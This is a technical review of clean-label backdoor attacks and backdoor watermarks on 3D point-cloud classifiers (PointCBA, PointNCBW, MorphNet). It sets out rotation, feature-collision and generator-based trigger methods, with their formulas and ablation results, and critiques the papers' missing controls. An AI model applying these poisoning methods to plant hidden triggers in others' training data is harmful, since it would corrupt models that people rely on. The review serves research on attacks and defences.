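
In the formula, *A* multiplies *X* but not *B* because the attacker rotates the table before adding the sphere. The sphere is therefore in the same place in every poisoned sample. If the attacker rotated both together, the sphere's position would vary between samples, because each table has its own rotation. The sphere sits near a corner of the unit cube that contains the shape, so turning that cube by 25° about its centre could move the sphere by a third of the cube's width, several times the sphere's radius.

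Li and colleagues distinguish the function that implants the trigger during training from the one that activates it at test time. The two are identical in their dirty-label attacks. PointCBA implants the trigger with both the rotation and the sphere, but activates it with the sphere alone. An upright chair with a sphere still has all the features of an ordinary chair, so the attack succeeds only if the model's learned response to the sphere outweighs its response to those features.

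The proposed explanation is that the network has trouble learning anything useful from a rotated table, whose features no longer look like a table's, so any pattern added to the shape becomes its dominant feature. This is the hard-sample argument again, with rotation making the samples hard.

This explanation may not hold, because the victim trains from scratch on a set in which half of the tables are rotated, so it could learn that rotated tables are tables. The clean model's features show which shapes were hard for that model, but the victim learns its own features from the poisoned data. Turner and colleagues had checked for this problem in images by measuring the loss without the trigger, but Li and colleagues report no such test on rotated tables. They instead support the explanation by changing the rotation and measuring the attack's success.

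### Success with and without the rotation

This ablation compares versions of the attack with one component removed or replaced. Li and colleagues poisoned PointNet++ by adding the sphere to upright shapes, to randomly rotated shapes, or to shapes with the optimised rotations. The distance in the table is the average feature distance between a poisoned sample and the rest of its class, computed as in the search.

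| Treatment before adding the sphere | Success rate, ModelNet10 | Success rate, ShapeNetPart | Feature distance, ModelNet10 | Feature distance, ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 23.8% | 19.0% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Random rotation | 40.2% | 41.0% | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| Optimised rotation | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.40 | 1.21 |

If all the feature vectors had length 1, a distance of 0.66 would correspond to an angle of about 39° between two vectors, and 1.40 to about 89°. The optimised tables' features would then have almost nothing in common with those of ordinary tables.

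Success rises with distance on both datasets, as expected from the hard-sample argument. *Wicked Oddities* also supports this argument, since on images it raised success by choosing hard samples without making any sample harder. But most of the gain here comes from rotating the shapes at all, rather than from optimising the rotation. Random rotation accounts for 16.4 of the 30 points gained on ModelNet10, or 55%, and for 22 of the 29.6 points on ShapeNetPart, or 74%.

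The search accounts for at most the remaining 13.6 and 7.6 points, and some of that may come from larger angles. If the random rotation angles were spread evenly between 0° and 25°, they averaged about 12.5°, whereas a search for the greatest distance would tend to choose angles near the limit. Testing a random axis with the angle fixed at 25° would separate the two effects, but the ablation does not include this test. The success rates are averages of three runs with no measure of spread, which matters more for a 7.6-point gap than for a 30-point one.

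The 23.8% success rate without rotation also needs an explanation, because on images a trigger added to correctly labelled samples often had almost no effect. Part of the rate may come from the success formula of Li and colleagues, which doesn't exclude the target class, and tables make up 9.8% of ModelNet10. If the evaluation followed the formula and every table with a sphere was classified as "table", the rates for all the other shapes would be about 15.5%, 33.7% and 48.8%, which leaves the order of the three versions unchanged.

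### The missing clean-model control

The sphere could cause some of what remains in any network, poisoned or not. Li and colleagues report clean models' accuracy on ordinary shapes (92.07% for PointNet++ on ModelNet10), but they don't report testing those models with the sphere as a control.

The ablation partly makes up for this. All three versions attack the same kind of network with the same sphere at test time, so the 30-point rise in success must come from the training data, not from the sphere's own effect. The sphere's success rate on a clean model is probably no higher than the 23.8%, since training on tables with spheres is unlikely to make a network less inclined to answer "table".

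This reasoning covers only PointNet++ on two datasets. PointCBA's highest success rate, 82.5%, was on PointNet with ModelNet10, and there is no version without rotation to compare it with. PointNet pools all the points at once, so a few points in an otherwise empty corner might have a considerable effect without any poisoning. Wei and colleagues ran a control on a clean PointNet, but it doesn't show whether this happens, because they measured whether a ball made the network reject a class, and PointCBA needs the opposite effect.

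### Why the sphere has to stay in one place

Li and colleagues also randomly varied the sphere's size and position. Changing the size made little difference, but as the range of positions grew, PointCBA's success rate fell to 19.9%, below the 23.8% for an unrotated table with a fixed sphere. Their dirty-label attack with the same kind of sphere remained effective despite the changes in position.

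The trigger's shape hardly matters. On ModelNet10, Li and colleagues measured 53.8% with a sphere, 53.0% with a cube and 50.6% with a cylinder. Even a single point reached 45.9%. So the network seems to respond mainly to points at a certain location, which fits how PointNet and its successors compute features from coordinates.

Shan, Lian and Wang (2025), in *STONE*, offer a theoretical account of why position matters, for dirty-label sphere triggers. They approximate the network by a kernel method, which classifies a cloud by its similarity to the training samples. If *d* is the distance between the sphere's position at test time and its position in training, the probability of the target class is roughly

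$$p(d) \approx \frac{a + b\,e^{-kd^2}}{c + b\,e^{-kd^2}}.$$

Here *a* is the cloud's total similarity to clean samples of the target class, *c* is its similarity to all clean samples, and *b* is its similarity to the poisoned samples when the sphere is in its training position. The constant *k* sets how quickly the similarity to the poisoned samples falls as the sphere moves away from that position. Far from it, the probability returns to *a*/*c*, its value without poison.

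The formula may also explain why a clean-label attack weakens more when the sphere positions vary. A dirty-label attacker trains the network on chairs with spheres, which closely resemble the chairs with spheres at test time, so *b* is large. PointCBA's poisoned samples are rotated tables, so *b* is smaller. With made-up values of *a* = 1, *c* = 10, and *b* = 90 for the dirty-label attack and 12 for the clean-label one, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.59. If scattering the spheres cut *b* to a quarter of its value in both attacks, the probabilities would fall to 0.72 and 0.31, and only the dirty-label attack would still give the target class a probability above half. This extends the analysis to a case that Shan and colleagues did not treat, and a kernel is only a rough model of a trained network.

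An attacker who controls the digital file can put the sphere exactly where it was in training, more precisely than someone could place a real object beside a real chair.

### Does the attacker need to know the victim's network?

In PointCBA's threat model, the attacker can access the training data, can alter only samples of the target class, and has a clean model, which by default shares the victim's structure. The victim trains from scratch, which Li and colleagues describe as the convention in 3D deep learning. This is a harder condition for the attacker, because several of the image attacks based on feature collision worked only when the victim reused existing features.

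Li and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong network structure. They used each of four networks to choose the rotations, then trained all four on each resulting dataset. The fourth network, PointCNN, applies a learned convolution to groups of nearby points. The success rates on the diagonal are for cases where the same network was used to choose the rotations and then trained on the resulting data.

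| Victim's network | Rotations chosen with PointNet | Rotations chosen with PointNet++ | Rotations chosen with PointCNN | Rotations chosen with DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.5% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 65.1% |
| PointNet++ | 40.9% | 53.8% | 48.7% | 47.1% |
| PointCNN | 52.1% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| DGCNN | 46.6% | 38.3% | 43.2% | 46.8% |

Data made with PointNet++ worked better on PointNet (68.1%) and PointCNN (60.6%) than on PointNet++ itself (53.8%), and worse on DGCNN (38.3%). The victim's structure therefore matters more than the attacker's guess about it. For any one victim, though, data made with the matching network always worked best, and a wrong guess lowered the result by 0.2 to 17.4 points.

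Wei and colleagues suggest that rotations that fool one network also fool others because nearly all of them use max-pooling, which handles the order of the points but not their orientation. They warn that such attacks may weaken if future networks become less sensitive to rotation. Earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation. Shapes optimised to fool one network also fooled another 80.6% to 95.8% of the time, but a single rotation drawn almost at random fooled the same networks 79.6% to 92.7% of the time. The optimisation therefore added little to the transfer, which came mostly from a weakness the networks share.

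The same seems to be true of PointCBA. Random rotation gave 40.2% against PointNet++ on ModelNet10. Rotations optimised on the three other networks gave 40.9%, 47.1% and 48.7%, so an attacker who optimised for the wrong network gained between 0.7 and 8.5 points over random rotation. Random rotation requires no clean model or knowledge of the victim's network, only some correctly labelled shapes of the target class to alter. This is much closer to the position of someone who contributes data to a shared collection.

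## How does feature collision work when the labels stay correct?

Feature collision moves a sample's features towards a chosen class. Wei and colleagues use it in PointNCBW, their watermark for point-cloud datasets. PointCBA instead moves a table's features away from those of other tables, in no particular direction.

The dataset owner acts as the attacker and picks a target class, such as "keyboard" in ModelNet40. They take shapes from other classes, such as chairs and lamps, and alter each one until its features in a surrogate network resemble those of a keyboard. They then add a small sphere and keep the true label. A model trained on the published dataset learns that an object with the sphere is not a keyboard. To check a suspicious model, the owner tests it on real keyboards with and without the sphere.

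In the main experiments, the owner altered 1% of the training set, or about 98 shapes in ModelNet40. The shapes can come from any class except the target, so the size of the target class no longer limits how many the owner can alter.

### Why the sphere becomes a negative trigger

The network is trained on shapes whose features resemble a keyboard's but whose labels are "chair", "lamp" and so on. The shapes come from many classes and are each distorted differently, so the sphere is the only thing they share. According to Wei and colleagues, the network therefore learns to treat the sphere as evidence against "keyboard". They call this a negative trigger. PointCBA's sphere is a positive trigger because it raises the probability of the target class.

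The loss function gives a more exact reason. For any class *k* other than the labelled one, the gradient on the logit is the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that the network wrongly gives to that class. If *h* is again the strength of the feature that responds to the sphere, η the learning rate, and *w<sub>k</sub>* the weight from that feature to class *k*, one training step gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k, \qquad \Delta w_k = -\eta\,p_k\,h \qquad (k \neq y).$$

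Suppose a network gives an ordinary chair a 0.1% probability of being a keyboard. Training on that chair with a sphere beside it hardly changes the weight connecting the sphere to "keyboard". If the owner alters the chair to raise that probability to 60%, the weight falls 600 times as fast. The network therefore doesn't learn the sphere unless the chair resembles the target class to it.

The same training step raises the weight from the sphere to the shape's true class. But if the owner draws evenly from the other 39 classes, each of those classes gets only two or three of the 98 shapes, while all 98 lower the weight for "keyboard". The model therefore learns not to predict "keyboard" when it sees the sphere, but doesn't learn to predict any particular other class.

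For this reason, Wei and colleagues don't report an attack success rate. Their watermark success rate (WSR) is the share of target-class shapes with the trigger that the model misclassifies:

$$\text{WSR} = \Pr\big[f(T(X)) \neq t \;\big|\; y = t\big].$$

A WSR of 80% is generally easier to reach than an attack success rate of 80%, because for WSR the trigger only has to work on one class of object and any wrong answer counts. An attack success rate usually covers objects of many classes and counts only one specific wrong answer, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

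*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses the term "negative trigger" in another sense, for a pattern that pushes even an unpoisoned model away from the target class. PointNCBW's sphere has almost no such effect until a model has trained on the altered shapes.

### How classical collision differs

In Saha and colleagues' image attack, the attacker alters samples of the target class so that their features resemble those of other objects with the trigger, and keeps the trigger out of the training data. PointNCBW alters samples of the other classes so that their features move closer to those of ordinary target-class samples, and includes a visible trigger in the training data.

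This last difference probably explains why PointNCBW works on networks trained from scratch. Shafahi and colleagues found that classical collision weakens when the victim retrains every layer, because the network moves the poisoned image back to its own class. A network trained on PointNCBW's data likewise has to move the altered chairs back to "chair". Because these chairs contain the sphere, the network can easily do this by relying on the sphere, which helps to plant the backdoor.

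The results fit this account. A PointNet trained from scratch on the watermarked ModelNet40 had a watermark success rate (WSR) of 82.1%. When Wei and colleagues pretrained the network before fine-tuning it on the watermarked data, the WSR was 61.3% with pretraining on ShapeNetPart and 53.1% with pretraining on PartNet, which has 24 object categories. (They describe PartNet as the better starting point, but their numbers show the opposite.) Fine-tuning on only a quarter of the watermarked ModelNet40 reduced the two rates to 38.1% and 25.1%, though that also left fewer altered shapes to learn from. Classical feature collision, by contrast, works better on a pretrained network than on one trained from scratch.

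Clean-label attacks with a positive trigger also do better when the trigger only has to work on one kind of object, as in the image attack by Saha and colleagues. Shan and colleagues describe a similar restriction in PointCBA-S, a 2025 point-cloud attack based on "feature entanglement". PointCBA-S succeeds more often than PointCBA, but the attacker has to put the trigger on a particular category of object.

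"Feature collision" can also mean something different in work on 3D data. In *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) perturb every training sample, keep all the labels and use no trigger. They want to make the dataset useless for unauthorized training. Their perturbations pull the features of each class together and push different classes apart, so the network learns the perturbations at the expense of the real shapes. PointNet's accuracy on unaltered ModelNet40 test shapes fell from 90.70% to 27.67%. PointNCBW, by contrast, has to leave accuracy nearly unchanged, because the dataset's owner wants legitimate users to benefit from the data. In its main test, PointNet's accuracy was 88.7% with the watermark and 89.2% without it.

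### Moving a chair towards the keyboards

The owner starts with a surrogate network, by default a PointNet, and a random set *D<sub>t</sub>* of shapes from the target class. Let *g* give the feature vector from the surrogate's second-to-last layer. For each shape *X<sub>s</sub>* to be altered, the first stage looks for the rotation that brings its features closest, on average, to those of the target shapes:

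$$\hat\theta = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{X_t \in D_t} \big\| g(X_s\,S(\theta)) - g(X_t) \big\|.$$

Here θ holds three angles, one for each axis, and *S*(θ) is the rotation matrix they define. The gradient descent starts from the best of 30 random rotations. Wei and colleagues describe the resulting rotations as subtle, but PointNCBW, unlike PointCBA, does not limit the angle, and its random starts cover the full circle about every axis.

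The second stage keeps this rotation and moves the points individually. If the matrix *V* holds one small shift for each point, the owner solves

$$\min_V\; \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{X_t \in D_t} \big\| g(X_s\,S(\hat\theta) + V) - g(X_t) \big\| + \lambda\,\|V\|_2.$$

The last term penalises large shifts, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, the search could pull points far off the chair's surface.

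Point shifts can easily overfit to the surrogate, meaning that they exploit quirks of that one network and have no effect on another. To reduce this, the search uses momentum. At step *k*, let *G<sub>k</sub>* be the gradient of the objective above and β the step size. The updates are

$$M_k = M_{k-1} + \frac{G_k}{\|G_k\|}, \qquad V_k = V_{k-1} - \beta M_k.$$

Each step follows the sum of all the gradients so far, with every gradient scaled to the same length. Directions that help over many steps build up in the sum and outweigh those that help only briefly. The search can therefore pass through a shallow minimum that exists only in the surrogate.

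As in PointCBA, the owner adds the sphere last, after the rotation. Here, the sphere replaces 50 randomly chosen points. Altering one shape takes about a second on a single graphics card, and altering all 98 takes less than two minutes.

### Which stage does the work?

Wei and colleagues removed parts of the method and trained four networks on each resulting version of ModelNet40. They always used a PointNet as the surrogate. The fourth network, PointASNL, adapts which points it samples and combines information from distant parts of a shape. The table gives the WSR.

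| Alteration before adding the sphere | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointASNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Point shifts only | 18.4% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 10.6% |
| Rotation only | 78.8% | 80.2% | 62.1% | 90.1% |
| Both, without momentum | 81.3% | 80.4% | 62.4% | 93.2% |
| Both | 82.1% | 81.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% |

The zeros in the first row are expected from the gradient. The model already gives an ordinary chair almost no probability of being a keyboard, so there is almost no error for training to correct by using the sphere. PointCBA still had some success without its rotation, but it used a positive trigger and a different measure.

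Rotation alone gives almost the full effect. Adding point shifts gains another 3.3 points on PointNet and 1.2 to 5.7 on the other networks. Without rotation, the shifts have some effect on PointNet, the network they were computed on, but little on the others. Momentum adds 0.8 points on PointNet and up to 3.1 on the others, which fits its purpose of helping the shifts transfer.

In PointCBA, random rotations accounted for much of the gain. PointNCBW's ablation doesn't include them, but a related test suggests that they would work less well in PointNCBW. With 15 starting rotations instead of 30, the watermark success rate on PointNet fell from 82.1% to 58.0%. A likely reason is that many rotations make a chair look unlike other chairs, but probably few make it look like a keyboard.

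The owner can also get a stronger watermark by allowing larger point shifts. Reducing λ to a fifth of its usual value raised the WSR to 86.2%, but it also raised the Chamfer distance from 0.004 to 0.012. Chamfer distance measures how far the points in each of two clouds lie from their nearest neighbours in the other. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing both stages with a larger ball of points, placed wherever it brought the features closest to the target class, but this reached a WSR of only 33.9% on PointNet.

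The choice of target class and trigger made little difference to the WSR. On ModelNet40, it stayed between 79.5% and 83.2% for five other target classes, including bottles, doors and guitars. Changing the sphere's size, position or number of points, or replacing it with a cube, gave a WSR between 80.4% and 85.1%. Each trigger was the same in training and testing, so these results don't measure the effect of placing it differently after training.

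### Other networks and feature distance

A dataset's owner can't know which network an accused company has used, so the watermark has to work even when the surrogate is a different network. Wei and colleagues used each of the four networks in turn as the surrogate and trained all four on every resulting dataset.

WSR was lowest on DGCNN when the surrogate was a different network, at 64.8% to 68.9%, compared with 88.2% when DGCNN was also the surrogate. The other three trained networks had rates between 72.4% and 100%, and each had its lowest rate on data made with DGCNN. DGCNN evidently responds to somewhat different features, and it was also among the harder networks to attack with PointCBA. Matching the surrogate to the trained network wasn't always best, since PointNet reached 95.2% on data made with PointASNL but 82.1% on data made with PointNet itself.

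To test whether nearness to the target class causes the effect, Wei and colleagues measured a relative distance,

$$D_r = \frac{\|\bar g(X_m) - \bar g(X_t)\|_2}{\|\bar g(X_t)\|_2},$$

where *ḡ*(*X<sub>m</sub>*) is the average feature vector of the altered shapes and *ḡ*(*X<sub>t</sub>*) that of the target class. The WSR rose as this distance fell. In PointCBA, success rose with distance from the sample's own class, so both methods support the view that a network learns the trigger from shapes it would otherwise get wrong.

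A distance between averages can be misleading, because two groups may have similar averages even if their members lie far apart. But Wei and colleagues also plotted the features of individual shapes in two dimensions. The selected shapes were scattered among the classes before the alteration and lay close to the target class afterwards.

### Testing a suspicious model

The owner can run the ownership test without seeing the model's weights or its training data. But the model does have to return probabilities, because the test uses more than its final answer. For each of *m* ordinary keyboards, the owner records *P<sub>b</sub>*, the probability of "keyboard" without the sphere, and *P<sub>v</sub>*, the probability with it. The null hypothesis is that the sphere lowers the probability by no more than a margin τ:

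$$H_0: P_b = P_v + \tau, \qquad H_1: P_b > P_v + \tau.$$

A single keyboard would not be enough, since any model makes some mistakes. *CBW* (2025), which applies backdoor watermarks to speaker-recognition data, gives the same reason for using a statistical test: an innocent classifier also produces the suspicious answer now and then. PointNCBW uses a paired t-test. If *d̄* is the average of the *m* differences *P<sub>b</sub>* − *P<sub>v</sub>* and *s* is their standard deviation, then

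$$t = \frac{\bar d - \tau}{s/\sqrt{m}}.$$

Pairing compares each keyboard with itself, so it doesn't matter that the model finds some keyboards harder than others.

The margin prevents false accusations. For a clean model with an average drop of 0.02 over 100 keyboards and a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.03, *t* is about 6.7 without a margin, which is enough for an accusation. With τ = 0.2, *t* is −60, which doesn't support one. For a watermarked model with an average drop of 0.87 and a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.3, *t* is still about 22 with the same margin. In the experiments, a margin of 0.05 was already enough to clear the clean model, with a p-value of 0.47.

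The watermark doesn't have to work every time. Wei and colleagues derived a condition for the test to succeed at significance level α. If every *P<sub>b</sub>* is above ζ and *W* is the WSR, the owner needs

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W + \zeta - \tau - 1) - t_\alpha\sqrt{W - W^2} > 0,$$

where *t*<sub>α</sub> is the critical value of the t-distribution. With 100 keyboards, ζ = 0.9, τ = 0.2 and a 5% significance level, a WSR of about 39% is enough. However, the proof treats the probability of "keyboard" as 0 for every misclassified shape and 1 for every other, so the result is a useful guide and not a strict guarantee. The transfer results are well above this level even for DGCNN, where the p-values were 10⁻⁶¹ or lower.

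### Ruling out other explanations

In addition to the clean-model control, Wei and colleagues tested a different trigger on a model trained on the watermarked data as a second control. These are the average drops for PointNet.

| Training data and trigger | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart | PartNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked data, owner's trigger | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Watermarked data, different trigger | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
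| Clean data, owner's trigger | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With PointNet++, the drops were between 0.88 and 0.97 for the watermarked models with the right trigger and 0.01 in every control.

The sphere has almost no effect on a clean model. On ModelNet40, about 98% of the drop comes from the training data. The test with a different trigger rules out the possibility that the watermark made the model fragile to any extra points. The first row of the ablation shows that putting spheres in the training data isn't enough, because the WSR was zero without the alterations. Together, these comparisons are stronger evidence that the poisoning caused the effect than the published results for PointCBA are.

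The control is so clean partly because nobody optimised the sphere. The owner uses a surrogate model to compute the alterations to the training shapes, but tests a model by adding only a plain sphere to ordinary keyboards.

*X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) takes the other approach in a clean-label watermark for chest X-rays. It trains a generator to make perturbations that change an unpoisoned classifier's prediction, then uses them in both the training data and the ownership test. The watermark shifted the predicted probability by 0.84 in a model trained on the watermarked X-rays, but also by 0.26 in an independent model that had not been trained on them. An earlier method tested in the paper shifted the independent model's predicted probability by 0.29, with a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold for an accusation. About a third of the effect in these cases comes from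 the perturbation itself.

PointNCBW's controls are too narrow for a real dispute because they cover only standard networks trained on clean versions of the same datasets. An accused company might have trained on sparser or noisier scans, and its model could react more strongly to a ball of extra points. To choose a margin, an owner would need to know how much the drop varies across many models that were not trained on the watermarked dataset.

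### Rotation, real objects and misuse

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on networks that are sensitive to rotation. If a network gave a rotated chair exactly the same features as an upright one, the first stage would have no effect. Only the point shifts would remain, and alone they reached 18.4% on PointNet.

Rotation-invariant networks already exist. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) compared ten architectures, including three designed to be rotation-invariant. Those three were the most robust to changes of pose but among the least robust to noise in four of the five domains tested, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. Training can also make ordinary networks less sensitive to rotation. Chowdhury and colleagues found that standard networks trained on a wider range of rotations lost only a fixed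 amount of accuracy, whatever the angle. Such training may be a more practical threat to the watermark, although the watermark kept most of its strength when Wei and colleagues trained PointNet on randomly rotated shapes.

The experiments are also entirely digital. The owner can put the sphere at exact coordinates in a file, but in a real scene its position and size might not match those in the training data. Wei and colleagues leave this for future work.

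A watermark of this kind also leaves a working backdoor in every legitimate user's model. The survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to backdoor watermarks in general, because they work by building errors into models. Wei and colleagues accept that somebody could exploit the trigger, but consider the threat minor because it affects only one class and doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. That depends on the class. Failing to recognise a keyboard is harmless, but if the owner of a driving dataset chose "pedestrian", anyone who knew the trigger might be able to stop a model from recognising one.

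## Can the perturbation itself serve as the trigger?

PointCBA and PointNCBW deform a shape and then add a sphere, but the attacker uses only the sphere at test time. Poisoning MorphNet, the attack by Tian and colleagues, uses the deformation itself as the trigger instead of a sphere. A neural network called a generator slightly reshapes each sample. At test time, the attacker runs an ordinary chair through the same generator with the code for "table", and the victim's model should then classify the chair as a table.

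The perturbation is different for every shape and target class, so the poisoned samples share no fixed pattern. *Information Blackhole* groups MorphNet with IRBA, a dirty-label attack whose trigger is also a deformation.

### How the generator reshapes a cloud

The generator *M* takes a cloud *X* and a target class *t*. A small network *u* first turns the cloud into features *d*, which then follow two branches. One branch passes *d* on unchanged. The other compresses *d* into a short vector *z*, attaches the class code *c<sub>t</sub>*, and decodes the result into new features. A final network *v* combines the two branches into a reshaped cloud:

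$$d = u(X), \qquad z = \mathrm{Enc}(d), \qquad M(X,t) = v\big(\big[\,d,\ \mathrm{Dec}([z, c_t])\,\big]\big).$$

Square brackets mean the vectors are joined end to end. The class code is a list with one entry per class, all zeros except for a 1 at the target class. Changing the position of the 1 changes the target, so one generator can attack all 40 classes of ModelNet40. The decoder makes one copy of *z* for each input point and attaches a position sampled from a sphere to each copy, so its output has as many points as the input.

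Tian and colleagues describe the two branches as implicitly separating a shape's low frequencies, which are its overall form, from its high frequencies, which are its fine detail. The unchanged branch is supposed to preserve the form, while the other hides the trigger in the detail. This is an interpretation of the design, since nothing in the network or its training explicitly separates frequencies. Most of the published examples do keep their overall form, although one lamp has a visibly bent pillar.

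The full generator stacks two such blocks. The second block receives the output of the first added to the original cloud, which gives it another chance to improve the trigger without losing the shape:

$$\hat X_1 = M_1(X, t), \qquad \hat X_2 = M_2(\hat X_1 + X,\ t).$$

One block gave a mean success rate of 57.4%, two gave 82.4% and three gave 79.9%. Tian and colleagues also adapted FoldingNet, an earlier network that folds a flat grid into a shape, to accept a target class. It reached 81.3%, almost as high as MorphNet's rate, so the main benefit of MorphNet's design is that it distorts the shapes less.

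### What the generator learns to do

The attacker first trains an ordinary PointNet on clean data. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that this clean model gives to class *t*, the generator's classification loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p_t\big(M(X_i, t)\big).$$

The sum covers every training shape paired with every class, so the generator learns to make the clean PointNet classify a chair as a table, a lamp, a car and so on.

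A second loss keeps the reshaped cloud close to the original. It uses Chamfer distance, which matches each point to the nearest point in the other cloud and adds up the squared distances in both directions:

$$d_{\text{CD}}(X, Y) = \sum_{x \in X} \min_{y \in Y} \|x-y\|^2 + \sum_{y \in Y} \min_{x \in X} \|x-y\|^2.$$

Suppose *X* is the four corners of a square, (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), and *Y* is the same square with the last corner raised to (1,1,0.5). The raised corner contributes 0.25 in each direction and the other three contribute nothing, so the distance is 0.5, regardless of the order in which the points are listed. Both directions are necessary. If *Y* were four copies of (0,0,0), the distances from *Y* to *X* would all be zero, and only the squared distances from *X* to *Y*, which add up to 4, would show that the square had collapsed.

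The generator's total loss is the classification loss plus λ times the Chamfer distances between each block's output and the original point cloud. A smaller λ makes the attack stronger but increases the distortion.

| λ | Mean success rate | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.6% | 2.12 |
| 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.28 |
| 0.02 | 82.4% | 3.81 |
| 0.01 | 83.1% | 6.37 |

The main experiments match the row with λ = 0.02. Lowering λ to 0.01 would raise the success rate by 0.7 percentage points and distortion by 67%. If the distance of 3.81 follows the formula above, it is the sum of 4,096 terms for two clouds of 2,048 points each, and the average term is about 0.0009. A typical point would then be about 0.03 from its nearest match, in shapes that usually fit inside a sphere of radius 1. Other papers scale Chamfer distance differently, so these values aren't comparable with the 0.004 that Wei and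 colleagues report for PointNCBW.

Chamfer distance does little to prevent stray points. Moving one point 0.5 away from a densely sampled surface adds about 0.25 to the total, because its former neighbours still cover the place it left. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already found in *LG-GAN* that Chamfer distance left isolated points in a similar generator, and that penalising the distance between each point and its original position worked better.

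Tian and colleagues add a third loss in a variant called MorphNet\*. They compute each point's average distance to its three nearest neighbours, then penalise the mean of the 30 largest values in the cloud. This should help the trigger survive a filter that deletes stray points, but it lowers the success rate without a filter from 82.4% to 62.8%. The Chamfer distance hardly changes, from 3.81 to 3.78, so a few stray points were probably responsible for much of the original success, which fits PointNet's use of max-pooling.

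### Results on 40 and 55 classes

The attacker poisons 30% of the samples and attacks every class at once. To measure success for one target class, Tian and colleagues morph the whole test set towards it and calculate the share of shapes that the model assigns to it. The mean over all classes was 82.4% on ModelNet40 and 76.7% on ShapeNetCore, which has 55 classes. The test set includes shapes that already belong to the target class, but an average class is only 2.5% of ModelNet40, so the mean there would still be about 82% without them.

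Accuracy on ordinary shapes changed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. It fell by about 1% when the attacker poisoned half of the samples.

For comparison, Tian and colleagues adapted two clean-label attacks to point clouds. Their version of Turner and colleagues' image attack uses 20 points in a straight line as the trigger. In the other, a 2020 attack on video models by Shihao Zhao and colleagues, the attacker optimises the trigger, here also 20 points, until a clean model predicts the target class. Both attacks first add an adversarial perturbation to the training samples. The table gives success rates on five classes of ModelNet40.

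| Target class | Adapted image attack | Adapted video attack | MorphNet | MorphNet\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 7.4% | 13.4% | 86.3% | 74.1% |
| Bottle | 15.8% | 21.6% | 58.6% | 33.3% |
| Guitar | 8.1% | 19.4% | 85.1% | 73.9% |
| Bed | 11.4% | 20.4% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Monitor | 16.2% | 17.1% | 77.1% | 71.2% |
| Mean | 11.7% | 18.3% | 75.5% | 61.5% |
| Chamfer distance | 7.12 | 8.06 | 3.81 | 3.78 |

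MorphNet did much better than the adapted attacks, even though they only had to plant a backdoor for one class at a time. But at test time, the adapted attacks could use just 20 of the 2,048 points, while MorphNet could move every point and compute a new change for each shape. Such a change may fool even an unpoisoned model, so the gap doesn't show that MorphNet plants a better backdoor.

### Which shapes does the attacker morph, and towards which class?

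According to Tian and colleagues, the attacker takes 30% of the clean samples "for each class" and morphs them towards that class. They don't say whether the samples already belong to that class, but the effect on training depends on it.

If the attacker morphs chairs towards "chair" and keeps the label "chair", the model can learn to associate the generator's changes with that label. If the attacker instead morphed tables towards "chair" and kept the label "table", the model would learn to ignore the changes or treat them as evidence against "chair", as with PointNCBW's negative trigger. Training on these tables would resemble adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a model on correctly labelled adversarial examples.

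The attacker almost certainly morphs shapes towards their own class. If the attacker instead took 30% of the whole dataset for each of the 40 classes, there would be twelve times as many poisoned samples as originals. Tian and colleagues also treat 30% as the poisoned share of a single class when they test whether a filter can find the poisoned samples. Success rises with the poison rate, which would be surprising if the poisoned samples trained the model to reject the trigger. If so, the attacker morphs about 2,950 of ModelNet40's 9,843 training shapes.

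The hard-sample argument then can't explain why the attack works. As with the trigger of Zeng and colleagues, the poisoned samples should be easier than ordinary ones, because the generator is meant to raise a probability that is already high.

The losses also do little to make the generator change a chair when its target is "chair". The classification loss is already close to zero, and any change increases the Chamfer distance, so the output with the lowest total loss is nearly the original chair. A poisoned sample made this way would contain almost no trigger. In practice, the generator may still alter the chair, because only one in 40 of its training pairs matches a shape with its own class and the same weights handle all of them. The code for "chair" may therefore produce similar changes in chairs and in other shapes. Tian and colleagues don't report how much the poisoned training samples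 change compared with the triggered test samples.

In *FFCBA*, a later paper on images, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025) deal with this problem directly. They also use a generator with a class code and morph images towards their own class. In one version, they train the generator on images blended with amplified fine detail from other images. This detail makes the class harder to recognise, so the generator has to learn a trigger strong enough to make the class recognisable again. In another version, they first train the generator to turn images of other classes into the target class, then fine-tune it on images that already belong to that class. They drop the penalty on visible changes during fine-tuning, so the generator isn't rewarded for leaving the image unchanged.

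Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) found in *Silent Killer* that a clean-label trigger of this type can be unreliable. They computed one perturbation that makes a clean model misclassify a chosen source class as a target class, then added it to correctly labelled images of the target class. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 78.7% of the time on average, but only 24.7% when the source was 3 and the target was 1. They hypothesise that the model ignores the perturbation when the target class is easy to recognise without it. Adjusting the poisoned images by gradient matching, a step MorphNet lacks, raised the average to 97.0%.

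### Backdoor or adversarial example?

MorphNet's triggered shapes are adversarial examples, since the generator learned to make a clean PointNet predict the target class. They might therefore fool any PointNet, including one trained on clean data. Testing them on a clean model would show how much of the 82.4% comes from poisoning. Tian and colleagues report no such test in the paper, and they don't mention one when they list the supplement's contents.

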